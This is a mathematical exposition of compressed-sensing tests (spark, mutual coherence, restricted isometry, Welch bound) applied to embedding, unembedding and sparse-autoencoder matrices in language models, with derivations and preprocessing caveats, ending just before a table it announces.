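# Restricted isometry and mutual coherence as tests of sparse recovery in learned weight matrices

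## Sparse features stored in fewer dimensions

Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics and signal processing that studies how to rebuild a long list of numbers from a much shorter one. This is impossible in general, but it can be done when the long list is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero, and the short list consists of suitable weighted sums of those entries. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have borrowed the theory because the same problem seems to arise there. A network's internal state is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, yet it appears to carry information about far more properties of the input. Compressed sensing gives conditions on a matrix under which the short list determines the sparse long one, and researchers can check whether the matrices in a trained network meet them.

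### Tokens, features and the model h = Wa

A vector is a list of d numbers, or equivalently an arrow in d-dimensional space. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Dividing it by the product of the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

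A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and these vectors are the model's input. The model's layers transform them in sequence, and the intermediate vectors are called activations. The unembedding matrix holds a second vector for each token. The inner product of this vector with the final activation is the token's score as the next token.

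What does an activation contain? Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should reveal that the text is about tennis, that it names these two players, that the event took place in England and that the victory was decisive. Each such property is a feature. The working model gives every feature i a fixed direction wᵢ and a value aᵢ that depends on the input, and the activation is the sum

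h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ, or h = Wa for short.

The dictionary W is a matrix with d rows and n columns, where n is larger than d. The vector a is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and the positions of those entries are its support. The headline above activates a few features and leaves many at zero. Token matrices have the same form. A single token is a vector a with one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and W maps it to that token's embedding.

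Whether activations have this form is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues assume they do and derive predictions, which they tested on two text-embedding models using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rewrite activations as sparse combinations of them. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. A fixed set of underlying directions would produce that pattern, though the evidence is indirect. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that span several dimensions, which a model with one direction per feature leaves out.

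### Why sparsity can single out one answer

Suppose we know W and h and want to find a. The system Wa = h has n unknowns and only d equations, so some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = 0. If a is a solution, the system has infinitely many solutions, because W(a + tv) = Wa + tWv = h for every number t.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, placing red, green and blue in a plane at 120° to one another. The three directions add up to zero, so the map sends v = (1, 1, 1) to zero. A dark red with red, green and blue values (1/3, 0, 0) therefore lands on the same point as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), which is the dark red plus (2/3)v.

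The standard choice among the solutions is the shortest a. It is unique and easy to compute, but it usually spreads h over nearly all the columns, which is useless if the true a is sparse. We can instead choose by sparsity. If we allow only nonnegative mixtures of at most two colours, salmon is excluded and no two of the remaining mixtures share a point.

The spark of a matrix W is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, equals the zero vector. Different k-sparse signed vectors always give different activations exactly when spark(W) > 2k.

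To prove this, suppose the spark exceeds 2k and two k-sparse vectors a and a′ give the same h. Then W(a − a′) = 0, and a − a′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If a − a′ were nonzero, some set of at most 2k columns of W would be linearly dependent, contradicting the assumption about the spark, so a = a′. For the converse, suppose the spark is at most 2k. Then Wv = 0 for some nonzero v with at most 2k nonzero entries. We can split those entries into two groups of at most k and write v = a − a′, where a holds the first group and a′ holds the second with its signs reversed. Both vectors are k-sparse and they differ, but Wa = Wa′.

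sparse-plex's *Recovery of exactly sparse signals*, part of the documentation of a software library, has the theorem in this two-way form. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, prove a slightly stronger version of the first half: a solution with fewer than spark(W)/2 nonzero entries is sparser than every other solution. So if somebody proposes an answer and we know the spark, counting nonzero entries is enough to confirm that no sparser one exists. This is unusual for a search problem over combinations, where normally one can check only that small changes bring no improvement.

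Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and uniqueness for all k-sparse vectors needs d ≥ 2k. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries has a spark of d + 1 with probability 1, which allows up to d/2 active features. However, the spark doesn't measure how close columns are to being dependent. Two columns with a cosine of 0.9999 count as independent, although a little noise in h would make them impossible to tell apart. The spark is also impractical to compute, because in general one has to search through subsets of columns. The two standard substitutes each fix one of these problems. Mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two columns, is easy to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. The restricted isometry property requires independence with a margin.

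### Five features in a plane

With d = 2 and n = 5, five unit vectors can be placed at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, so that their tips form a regular pentagon. The cosine is 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between non-neighbours. Any two vectors are linearly independent because no two lie on the same line, but any three are dependent because they share a plane. The spark is therefore 3, and the largest k that satisfies 2k < 3 is 1. If at most one feature is active, h determines which one, if any, and its value.

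With two active features, the guarantee no longer holds. If the vectors are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, vectors 2 and 5 sit symmetrically on either side of vector 1, and w₂ + w₅ = 0.618 w₁. Features 2 and 5, both at value 1, therefore produce the same activation as feature 1 alone at 0.618. Requiring nonnegative values worked for the two-colour mixtures but does not help here, because any h strictly between the directions of vectors 1 and 2 is a nonnegative mixture of features 1 and 2, of 1 and 3, and of 2 and 5.

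### Toy Models of Superposition

Training can produce this figure, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), a report from the AI company Anthropic. They trained very small networks on synthetic features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the feature vector a to h = Wa and then approximated a as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Wᵀh contains the inner product of h with each column of W, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

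The network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the data was dense, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the data was sparse, it stored all five in a pentagon. The pentagon was regular when all five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time. Elhage and colleagues called this storage of more features than dimensions superposition. They proposed that real networks also do it, using almost-orthogonal directions, and that neurons which respond to several unrelated things are a symptom of it.

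The pentagon works well when features are rarely active together. If only feature 1 is active, at value 1, the inner products are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Adding an offset of −0.309 before the ReLU sets all but the first to zero. It also shrinks the first to 0.691, which larger weights can correct. If features 2 and 5 are active instead, h is 0.618 w₁, and the same readout is positive only for feature 1, which is inactive. This is a serious error, but when each feature is active 5% of the time, only about 2% of inputs have two or more active features.

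In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing mainly to limit how many features a network can store in superposition. They treated the network as a weak recovery algorithm made of one linear map and one nonlinearity. Limits that hold for every recovery algorithm also hold for the network, so lower bounds on the dimension needed for recovery become upper bounds on superposition. They used the bound that recovering k active features out of n requires a dimension d at least of order k log(n/k). In their setting each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so k grows in proportion to n, and the number of features can be at most of order d / (p log(1/p)). Ignoring the unknown constant, this is about 7 features per dimension at p = 0.05 and about 145 at p = 0.001. They also noted that anyone who knew the feature directions could use compressed sensing to unfold a network's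 activations into those of a larger network without superposition.

These results came from toy models, and the paper acknowledged that they support few conclusions about real networks. The theory has advanced a good deal since then. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), which trains small networks to compute more functions than they have neurons, says that the storage of features in superposition is fairly well understood but that computing with them is not.

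### Uniqueness, search and readout

The pentagon example involves three questions that are better treated separately: whether h uniquely determines the sparse vector, whether an algorithm can find that vector, and whether the network itself reads it out. The spark settles only the first.

The obvious search tries every possible support. With 10 of 10,000 features active, there are about 3 × 10³³ supports. Bruckstein and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every matrix. Two faster methods succeed on matrices that are good enough.

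Basis pursuit keeps the requirement Wa = h but minimises the sum of the absolute values of a instead of the number of nonzero entries. This turns the search into a linear program, which standard software solves to the global optimum. The answer tends to be sparse for a reason that is easy to see with two unknowns and one equation. The solutions form a line, and the vectors with a given sum of absolute values form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As the diamond grows, it normally first touches the line at a corner, where one entry is zero. (The columns need equal lengths, or the method is biased towards long ones.) In the pentagon, basis pursuit correctly represents h = w₁ with feature 1, because the sum is 1, compared with 3.24 for features 2 and 5. It fails for h = w₂ + w₅, because the true combination has a sum of 2 and feature 1 alone gives 0.618. If we also require nonnegative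 values, basis pursuit recovers every mixture of two neighbouring features but no mixture of two non-neighbours. A method can therefore recover many sparse vectors even when there is no uniform guarantee, meaning one that covers every k-sparse vector.

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the support one column at a time. It starts with h as the residual, the part still to be explained, and picks the column with the largest absolute cosine to it. It then refits the values of all the columns chosen so far by least squares, subtracts the result from h to get a new residual, and repeats until the residual is zero. The refitting makes the residual orthogonal to every chosen column, so the method never picks the same one twice. It also never removes a column it has chosen. Given w₂ + w₅, it picks vector 1, finds a residual of zero and stops. Bruckstein and colleagues mention worse cases, in which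 a sparse solution exists but the greedy choices lead to a dense one. In *Greed is Good*, Tropp found a single sufficient condition under which both this method and basis pursuit recover the sparse vector.

A network's next layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity once, rather than running either algorithm. Elhage and colleagues assumed that the next layer can access any feature that has its own direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that a feature can have its own direction without being accessible in this way. Basis pursuit can recover every k-sparse vector exactly with a dimension of order k log(n/k). If one fixed linear map has to read all the features to within a fixed error, the dimension must grow almost as k². Adding an offset and an activation function to the readout does not much change this requirement.

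The quadratic requirement applies to a uniform guarantee, though. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the support in advance, draws the feature directions at random and requires only a high probability of success. A dimension of order k log n is then enough for a one-step linear readout. Without noise, for 10 active features out of 10,000, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,160 dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for the toy model's readout when features are either on or off. If the directions are suitably spread out, the readout identifies the support of typical inputs with up to order d/log n active features, but it does so for all inputs only up to order √d active features.

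Readout can also succeed where the spark condition fails. Shi and colleagues consider two on-or-off features stored in one dimension as +1 and −1. The spark is 2, so even a single active feature can't be identified if feature values may have either sign. But these values are never negative, and a ReLU readout errs only when both features are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently, the ReLU readout explains 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains only 50%.

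Garg and colleagues point out that a readout may use a different vector for each feature than the one that stores it. The readout vector must be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features, and such vectors can exist even when many of the stored directions are strongly correlated with one another. The cosines between columns of W therefore do not alone determine whether a feature can be read out.

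## Choosing and preparing the weight matrix to test

Software can compute a coherence for any matrix in a trained model, but the result is relevant to sparse recovery only if the matrix is the W in an equation h = Wa, where a is sparse and h is a vector that the model or the researcher produces. Routine preparation steps, such as subtracting a mean, can change the coherence a great deal, and some also change the equation.

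### What the sparse vector stands for

For an embedding matrix, the natural choice of a is a bag of tokens, in which entry i counts how often token i occurs in a text. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) use this choice in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*. They add up the vectors of all the words in a document. Because they compute this sum themselves, it exactly equals W times the document's word counts, and recovering a from it means recovering the words without their order. The entries of a are nonnegative whole numbers, and k is the number of distinct words. A uniform guarantee would also have to cover random sets of words, which don't resemble real documents.

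A transformer does not start from such a sum. It keeps one vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. At the input of GPT-2, the vector is one token's embedding plus a vector for the position. Later layers add outputs from other weight matrices. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the vector's norm grows exponentially through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. This is only indirect evidence that the later layers supply most of the final vector.

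Treating a residual-stream vector h as a sparse sum of token directions assumes that h combines far fewer than d columns of W. This assumption needs separate evidence, because if W has full rank, every h is a combination of at most d columns, and finding some combination doesn't support the assumption.

For an unembedding matrix, a would have positive entries for tokens that an activation promotes and negative entries for tokens that it suppresses. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons whose outputs promote or suppress particular vocabulary items, which makes this reading plausible for what those neurons add to the residual stream, but it remains an assumption for the whole final activation. The model itself computes the scores Wᵀh, which are not the sparse a because nearly every token gets a nonzero score. If h = Wa, the scores are WᵀWa, which mixes the entries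 of a through the inner products between columns of W.

A sparse autoencoder is designed to approximate h as Wa, where W is the decoder, the matrix of learned directions, and a holds the feature activations. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes this model as h ≈ Fa, with F in place of W. The reconstruction error acts as noise in the recovery problem. Many autoencoders also add a constant vector to the reconstruction, and one has to subtract it from h before solving for a.

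### From stored weights to columns

Software often stores token matrices with one row per token, but the theory needs one column per token. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so its W should be 768 × 50,257. A 50,257 × 768 matrix has far more equations than unknowns and normally allows at most one solution, so it would pass a uniqueness test because of its shape alone.

Some models use the same weights for embedding and unembedding, which is called tying, and others learn two separate matrices. Tied weights can still yield two matrices to test, because a normalisation layer stands in front of the unembedding. In GPT-2 this layer is LayerNorm. It subtracts from a vector x the mean of its d entries, divides by their standard deviation σ(x), multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If x̂ is the vector after the division, γ the gains and β the offsets,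 the score of token i is

wᵢ · (γ ⊙ x̂ + β) = (γ ⊙ wᵢ) · x̂ + wᵢ · β,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Folding in the gains means replacing wᵢ with γ ⊙ wᵢ and treating wᵢ · β as a fixed bias for token i. The division by σ(x) cannot go into the weights, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out, because it depends on the input. That is harmless for finding the support, since dividing h by a positive number divides every entry of a by the same number.

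Folding preserves the scores but not the equation h = Wa. If we ignore the offsets and γ ⊙ x̂ is a sparse sum of the original columns, then x̂ is the same sparse sum of those columns divided by the gains, whereas folding multiplies them by the gains. The folded matrix is the right one for studying the directions along which the model reads out scores, but using it as a dictionary requires a new assumption that x̂ is a sparse sum of the folded columns.

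The embedding matrix writes to the residual stream. Every layer of GPT-2 that reads the stream first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, so subtracting from each embedding column the mean of its own d entries doesn't affect the output. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction, so users should switch off bias folding and the centring that goes with gain folding for these models, according to the documentation of the `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying model internals.

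Two analyses of the same model may therefore use different weight values. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), TransformerLens 2.16.1 applied these changes by default, while version 3, from April 2026, loads the original weights unless the user asks for the changes. The paper also measured their effect on attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions, by comparing the 60 most similar pairs of heads in GPT-2 small before and after preprocessing. Only 16 of the 60 pairs remained in the top 60 under one common similarity score, while 57 remained under a score that compares subspaces.

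Another decision is whether to keep columns for vocabulary entries that no text uses. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) combined GPT-2's tokenizer with a vocabulary size of 50,304. The 47 extra columns are presumably padding, since 50,304 is a multiple of 128. If two unused columns are almost parallel, the coherence is close to 1 regardless of the other columns. Yi and Tan (2015) note in *Invariance of the spark, NSP order and RIP order under elementary transformations* that a column of zeros reduces the spark to 1 and rules out the restricted isometry property at every order. Dropping padding is easy to justify because a is always zero there, but dropping real, rarely trained tokens limits the claim to texts without them. Removing columns can never raise the coherence or lower the spark, so the rule for exclusion should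 be fixed before anyone sees the result.

The last step is to scale the columns to unit length. If column i has length ℓᵢ, dividing it by ℓᵢ multiplies its coefficient aᵢ by ℓᵢ, which leaves the support unchanged. The isometry constants and basis pursuit depend on column length, though coherence does not. Scaling comes last because folding and projection both change the lengths.

### A component shared by all columns

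Token vectors often share a common direction. Suppose that a unit vector u accounts for 30% of each unit column's squared length:

wᵢ = √0.3 u + √0.7 rᵢ,

where rᵢ is a unit vector at right angles to u. The cosine between two columns is then

wᵢ · wⱼ = 0.3 + 0.7 (rᵢ · rⱼ).

If the rᵢ are unrelated, their cosines are near zero. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so most cosines between columns lie within 0.05 of 0.3, even if the tokens have nothing in common.

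The shared part also distorts lengths, and the distortion grows with the number of active entries. A sum of ten orthogonal unit columns has squared length 10. If every pair has a cosine of 0.3 instead, the squared length is 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37. But the shared part cancels in the difference between two columns.

The mean column reveals u if the columns' components along u all have the same sign. If half of the columns contain +√0.3 u and the other half −√0.3 u, the absolute cosines are still near 0.3, but the shared parts cancel in the mean. The leading singular vector of W, the direction in which the columns have the most total squared length, is then a better estimate of u.

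### Subtracting the mean or projecting it out

Let m be the mean of the n columns, and subtract it from each of them. The new matrix maps a to

(w₁ − m)a₁ + … + (wₙ − m)aₙ = h − sm, where s = a₁ + … + aₙ.

If s is known, the right-hand side of the new system can be computed. For a text of ten tokens, s is 10 and the right-hand side is h − 10m. For feature activations or promoted tokens, s is usually unknown, so the right-hand side is too, and using h in its place would pose a different problem.

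Subtracting the mean can also create linear dependencies. The perpendicular columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have mean (½, ½), and after subtraction they point in opposite directions, so their cosine goes from 0 to −1. The distortion is usually slight in a large dictionary, but a column equal to the mean becomes zero in a dictionary of any size. Yi and Tan prove that row operations and rescaling columns preserve the spark, but that adding one column to another can change it. Subtracting the mean adds multiples of columns to one another.

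Projection avoids the unknown sum s. For a unit vector u, the matrix P = I − uuᵀ removes the u-component of any vector. Multiplying both sides of Wa = h by P gives PWa = Ph, which every solution of the original equation satisfies for any value of s. Projection discards one equation, uᵀWa = uᵀh, so the projected system may have additional solutions. If PW guarantees a unique k-sparse solution, so does W, but W may still pass the test if PW fails.

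In the 30% example, the discarded equation is √0.3 s = uᵀh, so the shared component determines only the sum of the coefficients, s. If the rᵢ also average to zero, subtracting the mean and projecting produce the same matrix, and s can be computed from h. This will hold only approximately for a trained matrix.

A separate reason to subtract the mean vector m from an unembedding matrix is that this leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. It subtracts the same amount, m · h, from every token's score wᵢ · h. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the common factor exp(−m · h) cancels. Stollenwerk and colleagues use this in training by subtracting the mean output vector after each update to keep the scores from growing too large. The argument doesn't hold for models such as Gemma 2 that apply a tanh to each score before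 the softmax. The shift can also change the training loss. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that it affects z-loss, a penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator.

Because of the same cancellation, adding any vector c to every unembedding column leaves the probabilities unchanged. As c grows, the cosines between columns all approach 1. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the coherence of its unembedding matrix, and subtracting the mean is one convention for choosing a version. It may be the only option for outsiders. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) observes that commercial interfaces typically return only log-probabilities, from which one can compute the centred scores but not the originals. This argument concerns Wᵀh, so it doesn't show that h = Wa holds for the centred columns.

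### Invertible transformations and whitening

If T is an invertible d × d matrix, then TWa = Th has the same solutions as Wa = h, because multiplying the first equation by T⁻¹ gives the second. W and TW therefore have the same spark, and basis pursuit returns the same answer for both equations. The cosines between columns generally differ, because the inner product of Twᵢ and Twⱼ is wᵢᵀTᵀTwⱼ rather than wᵢᵀwⱼ.

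Take three unit columns in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, 0.866).

Suppose W has columns w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.5, 0.866) and w₃ = (−0.5, 0.866), so its coherence is 0.5. Let T stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 3. The columns of TW are (3, 0), (1.5, 0.866) and (−1.5, 0.866), which point at 0°, 30° and 150°, and the coherence rises to 0.866. Now let h = 2w₂ = (1, 1.732). Because T is invertible, Wa = h and TWa = Th have the same solutions, a = (t, 2 − t, t) for every number t. The only solution with a single nonzero entry is (0, 2, 0).

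The restricted isometry constant δ₂ is the largest relative error in squared length that a matrix makes on vectors with two nonzero entries. For unit columns it equals the coherence, so after rescaling it also rises from 0.5 to 0.866. More generally, Cahill, Chen and Wang (2015) point out in *The gap between the null space property and the restricted isometry property* that even if all the columns of a matrix are nearly orthogonal, some invertible T makes two of them nearly parallel. This is consistent with Yi and Tan's theorem that row operations preserve the order of the restricted isometry property, because their definition accepts any pair of positive bounds on the change in length. Whether a matrix meets that definition therefore depends on whether its columns are independent, but not on how close they are to being dependent.

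A high coherence for W therefore doesn't rule out recovery, and a low coherence for any one TW can establish it. Starting from the columns at 0°, 30° and 150°, T⁻¹ would reduce the coherence from 0.866 to 0.5. Cahill and colleagues prove a corresponding result, that basis pursuit on W recovers sparse vectors exactly if a matrix with a good isometry constant sends the same vectors to zero as W does. (If the test on TW involved rescaling its columns, basis pursuit on W must use the same scaling.) The guarantee is weaker when h is noisy, because the error bound contains a factor √(n/k), about 71 for ten active tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The bound grows further if W shrinks some direction almost to zero. Failing to find a good T doesn't rule out recovery either, since Cahill and colleagues also construct matrices for which basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector although no T gives a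 good isometry constant. Orthogonal matching pursuit depends more directly on the choice of T, because it picks columns by their cosines, which T changes.

A network's hidden coordinates can sometimes be changed without affecting its predictions. Cain did this in small trained image classifiers by multiplying the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix T and the next layer's weights by its inverse. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the cosines between hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean overlap of 0.72. The result applies only partly to transformers, because their normalisation layers depend on a vector's length or spread in the model's own coordinates, which an arbitrary T would change.

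Whitening is a standard choice of T. It uses T = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of some set of vectors. Multiplying by T makes those vectors vary equally in all directions. Cain computes Σ from hidden states, while *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) computes it from the embedding vectors themselves. The two choices generally give different coherences. Once the choice is fixed, the coherence is well defined, because whitened versions of the same vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves cosines, as *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) explains. Multiplying the vectors by some other invertible matrix before whitening therefore does not change the final cosines.

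The usual recipe subtracts the mean before multiplying by T, which changes the recovery problem as described above. One can skip the subtraction and compute T from the average of wwᵀ over the columns instead of the covariance. In the 30% example with 768 dimensions and the rest of the squared length spread evenly, this reduces the shared direction from 30% of each column's squared length to 1/768. Cosines between unrelated columns then centre on about 0.001. Unlike projection, multiplying by T discards no equations. The shared component had raised the coherence to 0.3 without making any sparse vector harder to identify from an exact h.

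*Isotropy Matters* (2024) warns that whitening greatly amplifies directions in which the vectors hardly vary, along with any noise there, and limits the effect by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue of Σ. The resulting T is still invertible, so the equation keeps its solutions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that a sparse autoencoder trained on an unembedding matrix without whitening learned features with no coherent meaning.

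The same recovery problem can thus have a raw coherence of 0.9 and a whitened coherence of 0.4. Reported values are comparable only if each comes with the list of excluded tokens, an account of how gains and means were treated, and the matrix T, including the vectors used to compute Σ.

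## Computing mutual coherence and the sparsity it guarantees

When the columns of W have unit length, the cosine between two of them is their inner product, so the mutual coherence is

μ = max |wᵢ · wⱼ| over all i ≠ j.

Mutual coherence is 0 if all the columns are orthogonal, which is impossible when n exceeds d, and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. It gives a number k such that every k-sparse vector is recoverable, but k is very small for a matrix the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

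### Computing the cosines

The Gram matrix, WᵀW, contains the cosine of the angle between every pair of columns. With 50,257 columns, there are about 1.26 billion pairs. In 768 dimensions, the full product requires about 4 trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Memory is the tighter constraint, since the Gram matrix would occupy about 10 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

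The solution is to compute the cosines in blocks. Multiplying the transpose of 1,000 columns by W gives a 1,000 × 50,257 table of cosines, which takes about 200 megabytes. The program sets each column's cosine with itself to zero, updates the running maximum and a histogram of absolute cosines, and discards the block. The full search takes 51 blocks and covers each pair twice, which is harmless. 32-bit arithmetic is safer than 16-bit, because coarse rounding can make two nearly parallel columns appear exactly parallel.

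A coherence of 0.9 can come from one pair of near-duplicate columns or from thousands, and the two cases need different remedies. Recording which pair attains the maximum, along with each column's largest absolute cosine, helps distinguish them. Tropp calls coherence a blunt instrument because it reflects only the most extreme correlations in the dictionary.

### From coherence to a guarantee

Suppose that

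k < ½(1 + 1/μ), or equivalently (2k − 1)μ < 1.

Then no two k-sparse vectors give the same activation, and both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every k-sparse vector from h = Wa. Donoho and Elad, and separately Gribonval and Nielsen, proved the result for basis pursuit in 2003, and Tropp extended it to orthogonal matching pursuit.

Uniqueness follows from a lower bound on the spark. Let Wv = 0 for a nonzero vector v with p nonzero entries, and let vᵢ be the entry with the largest absolute value. The inner product of wᵢ with Wv is zero, so

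vᵢ = −(sum over j ≠ i of vⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)).

The sum has p − 1 nonzero coefficients vⱼ. None of them exceeds vᵢ in absolute value, and no cosine exceeds μ, so |vᵢ| ≤ (p − 1)μ|vᵢ|. Dividing by |vᵢ| gives p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Every linearly dependent set of columns therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ members, so spark(W) ≥ 1 + 1/μ. If k < ½(1 + 1/μ), then 2k < spark(W), which is the condition for uniqueness.

The argument for basis pursuit is similar. Any other solution has the form a + e with We = 0. Let T be the sum of the absolute values of e. Taking the inner product of We with each column gives |eᵢ| ≤ μ(T − |eᵢ|), so no entry of e exceeds μT/(1 + μ) in absolute value. The absolute values of any k entries then sum to less than T/2. Replacing a with a + e lowers the sum of absolute values on the support of a by less than T/2, if at all, and raises it by more than T/2 elsewhere. Hence a has the smallest sum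 of any solution, and basis pursuit finds a.

For orthogonal matching pursuit, let a₁ be the largest active coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of h with w₁ has absolute value at least |a₁|(1 − (k − 1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 active columns can cancel at most |a₁|μ. The inner product of h with an inactive column has absolute value at most |a₁|kμ. The method therefore selects an active column if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is the same condition as before. After refitting, the residual is still a combination of the same k columns, so the argument applies at every step, and the method stops with the right answer after at most k steps.

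No better bound is possible if μ is all we know. The four unit vectors from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners have pairwise cosines of −1/3, so μ = 1/3 and the guarantee requires k < 2. They add up to zero, so w₁ + w₂ = −w₃ − w₄, and two different coefficient vectors, each with two active entries, give the same activation. Tropp makes the same point with d + 1 equally spread vectors in d dimensions.

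For a particular matrix, though, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a 100 × 200 matrix with independent Gaussian entries and found a coherence of 0.424. The coherence bound is 1.68, so its guarantee holds only for k = 1. But the spark is 101, so every solution with up to 50 nonzero entries is the sparsest one.

The condition requires μ below 1/3 for two active features, below 1/5 for three, and below 1/19, or about 0.053, for ten. For one active feature it requires only μ < 1, so any matrix without two parallel columns passes. If any pair of columns has a cosine of 1/3 or more, the matrix gets no guarantee beyond k = 1, so a search used only to determine the guarantee can stop when it finds such a pair.

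### The Welch bound

How low can the coherence be? A matrix with more columns than rows must have some overlap between columns, and the Welch bound gives the least amount:

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

The proof takes a few lines. The Gram matrix WᵀW has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because W has only d rows. For d numbers with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/d. This sum is also the sum of all squared entries of WᵀW, of which the diagonal contributes n. The n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal therefore have squares that average at least

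(n²/d − n) / (n(n − 1)) = (n − d) / (d(n − 1)),

and the largest square is at least as big as the average.

For d = 768 and n = 50,257, the average squared cosine is at least 49,489 / (768 × 50,256) ≈ 0.00128, so μ is at least 0.0358 and ½(1 + 1/μ) is at most 14.46. The coherence guarantee therefore cannot exceed k = 14 for any matrix of this shape, however it is trained.

The proof also shows that the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs of columns, not just the largest cosine, must be at least 0.0358, so a lower value indicates a bug in the software. One can compute it without going through the pairs, because the squared entries of WᵀW and of the much smaller 768 × 768 matrix WWᵀ have the same sum. A value well above 0.0358 suggests that the columns are concentrated in some directions, as in the 30% example above, where they share a component.

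A matrix reaches the Welch bound only if its columns form an equiangular tight frame, meaning that the absolute cosines between them are all equal and so are the nonzero eigenvalues of their Gram matrix. *Two are better than one* (2011) notes that such a frame has at most d² vectors in d dimensions, so larger dictionaries cannot reach the bound. GPT-2's vocabulary is well below 768² = 589,824, but the limit matters a great deal in low dimensions. For 55 vectors in three dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.567, while the same paper's bound for n real vectors in three dimensions, 1 − 4/n + 2/n², gives 0.928. Anyone who compares a toy model with the Welch bound alone may conclude that training spread the features badly when no arrangement would have done much better.

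Large dictionaries with almost the lowest possible coherence exist, at least with complex numbers. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), in *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3 − o(1))*, describe a standard family. For an odd prime p, each choice of a and b gives a vector with entries exp(2πi(ax² + bx)/p)/√p for x = 0, 1, …, p − 1. The inner product of two different vectors is either 0 or 1/√p in absolute value. The prime p = 769 gives 591,361 vectors in 769 complex dimensions with a coherence of 0.0361, for which the guarantee is k = 14. Their low coherence comes from exact algebraic cancellation, which nothing in the training of a language model obviously produces.

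### Random directions

Directions drawn independently and uniformly at random are a more realistic comparison. A typical cosine between two of them is about as large as the Welch bound, but the coherence is the largest of 1.26 billion cosines in absolute value.

Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, worked out how this maximum behaves. When ln n is small compared with d, the coherence is close to 2√(ln n / d), which is 0.24 for GPT-2's dimensions. They also found the limiting distribution. The quantity

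d ln(1 − μ²) + 4 ln n − ln ln n

falls below y with a probability that approaches 1 − exp(−e^(y/2)/√(8π)). For d = 768 and n = 50,257, this puts the median coherence at 0.221 and 98% of draws between 0.21 and 0.243. The bound ½(1 + 1/μ) is then 2.76 at the median and stays between 2 and 3 over that whole range, so the guarantee is k = 2.

The following table varies the dimension and keeps the number of matrix columns at 50,257. The table's last column gives the largest k for which the spark of a random matrix ensures uniqueness.

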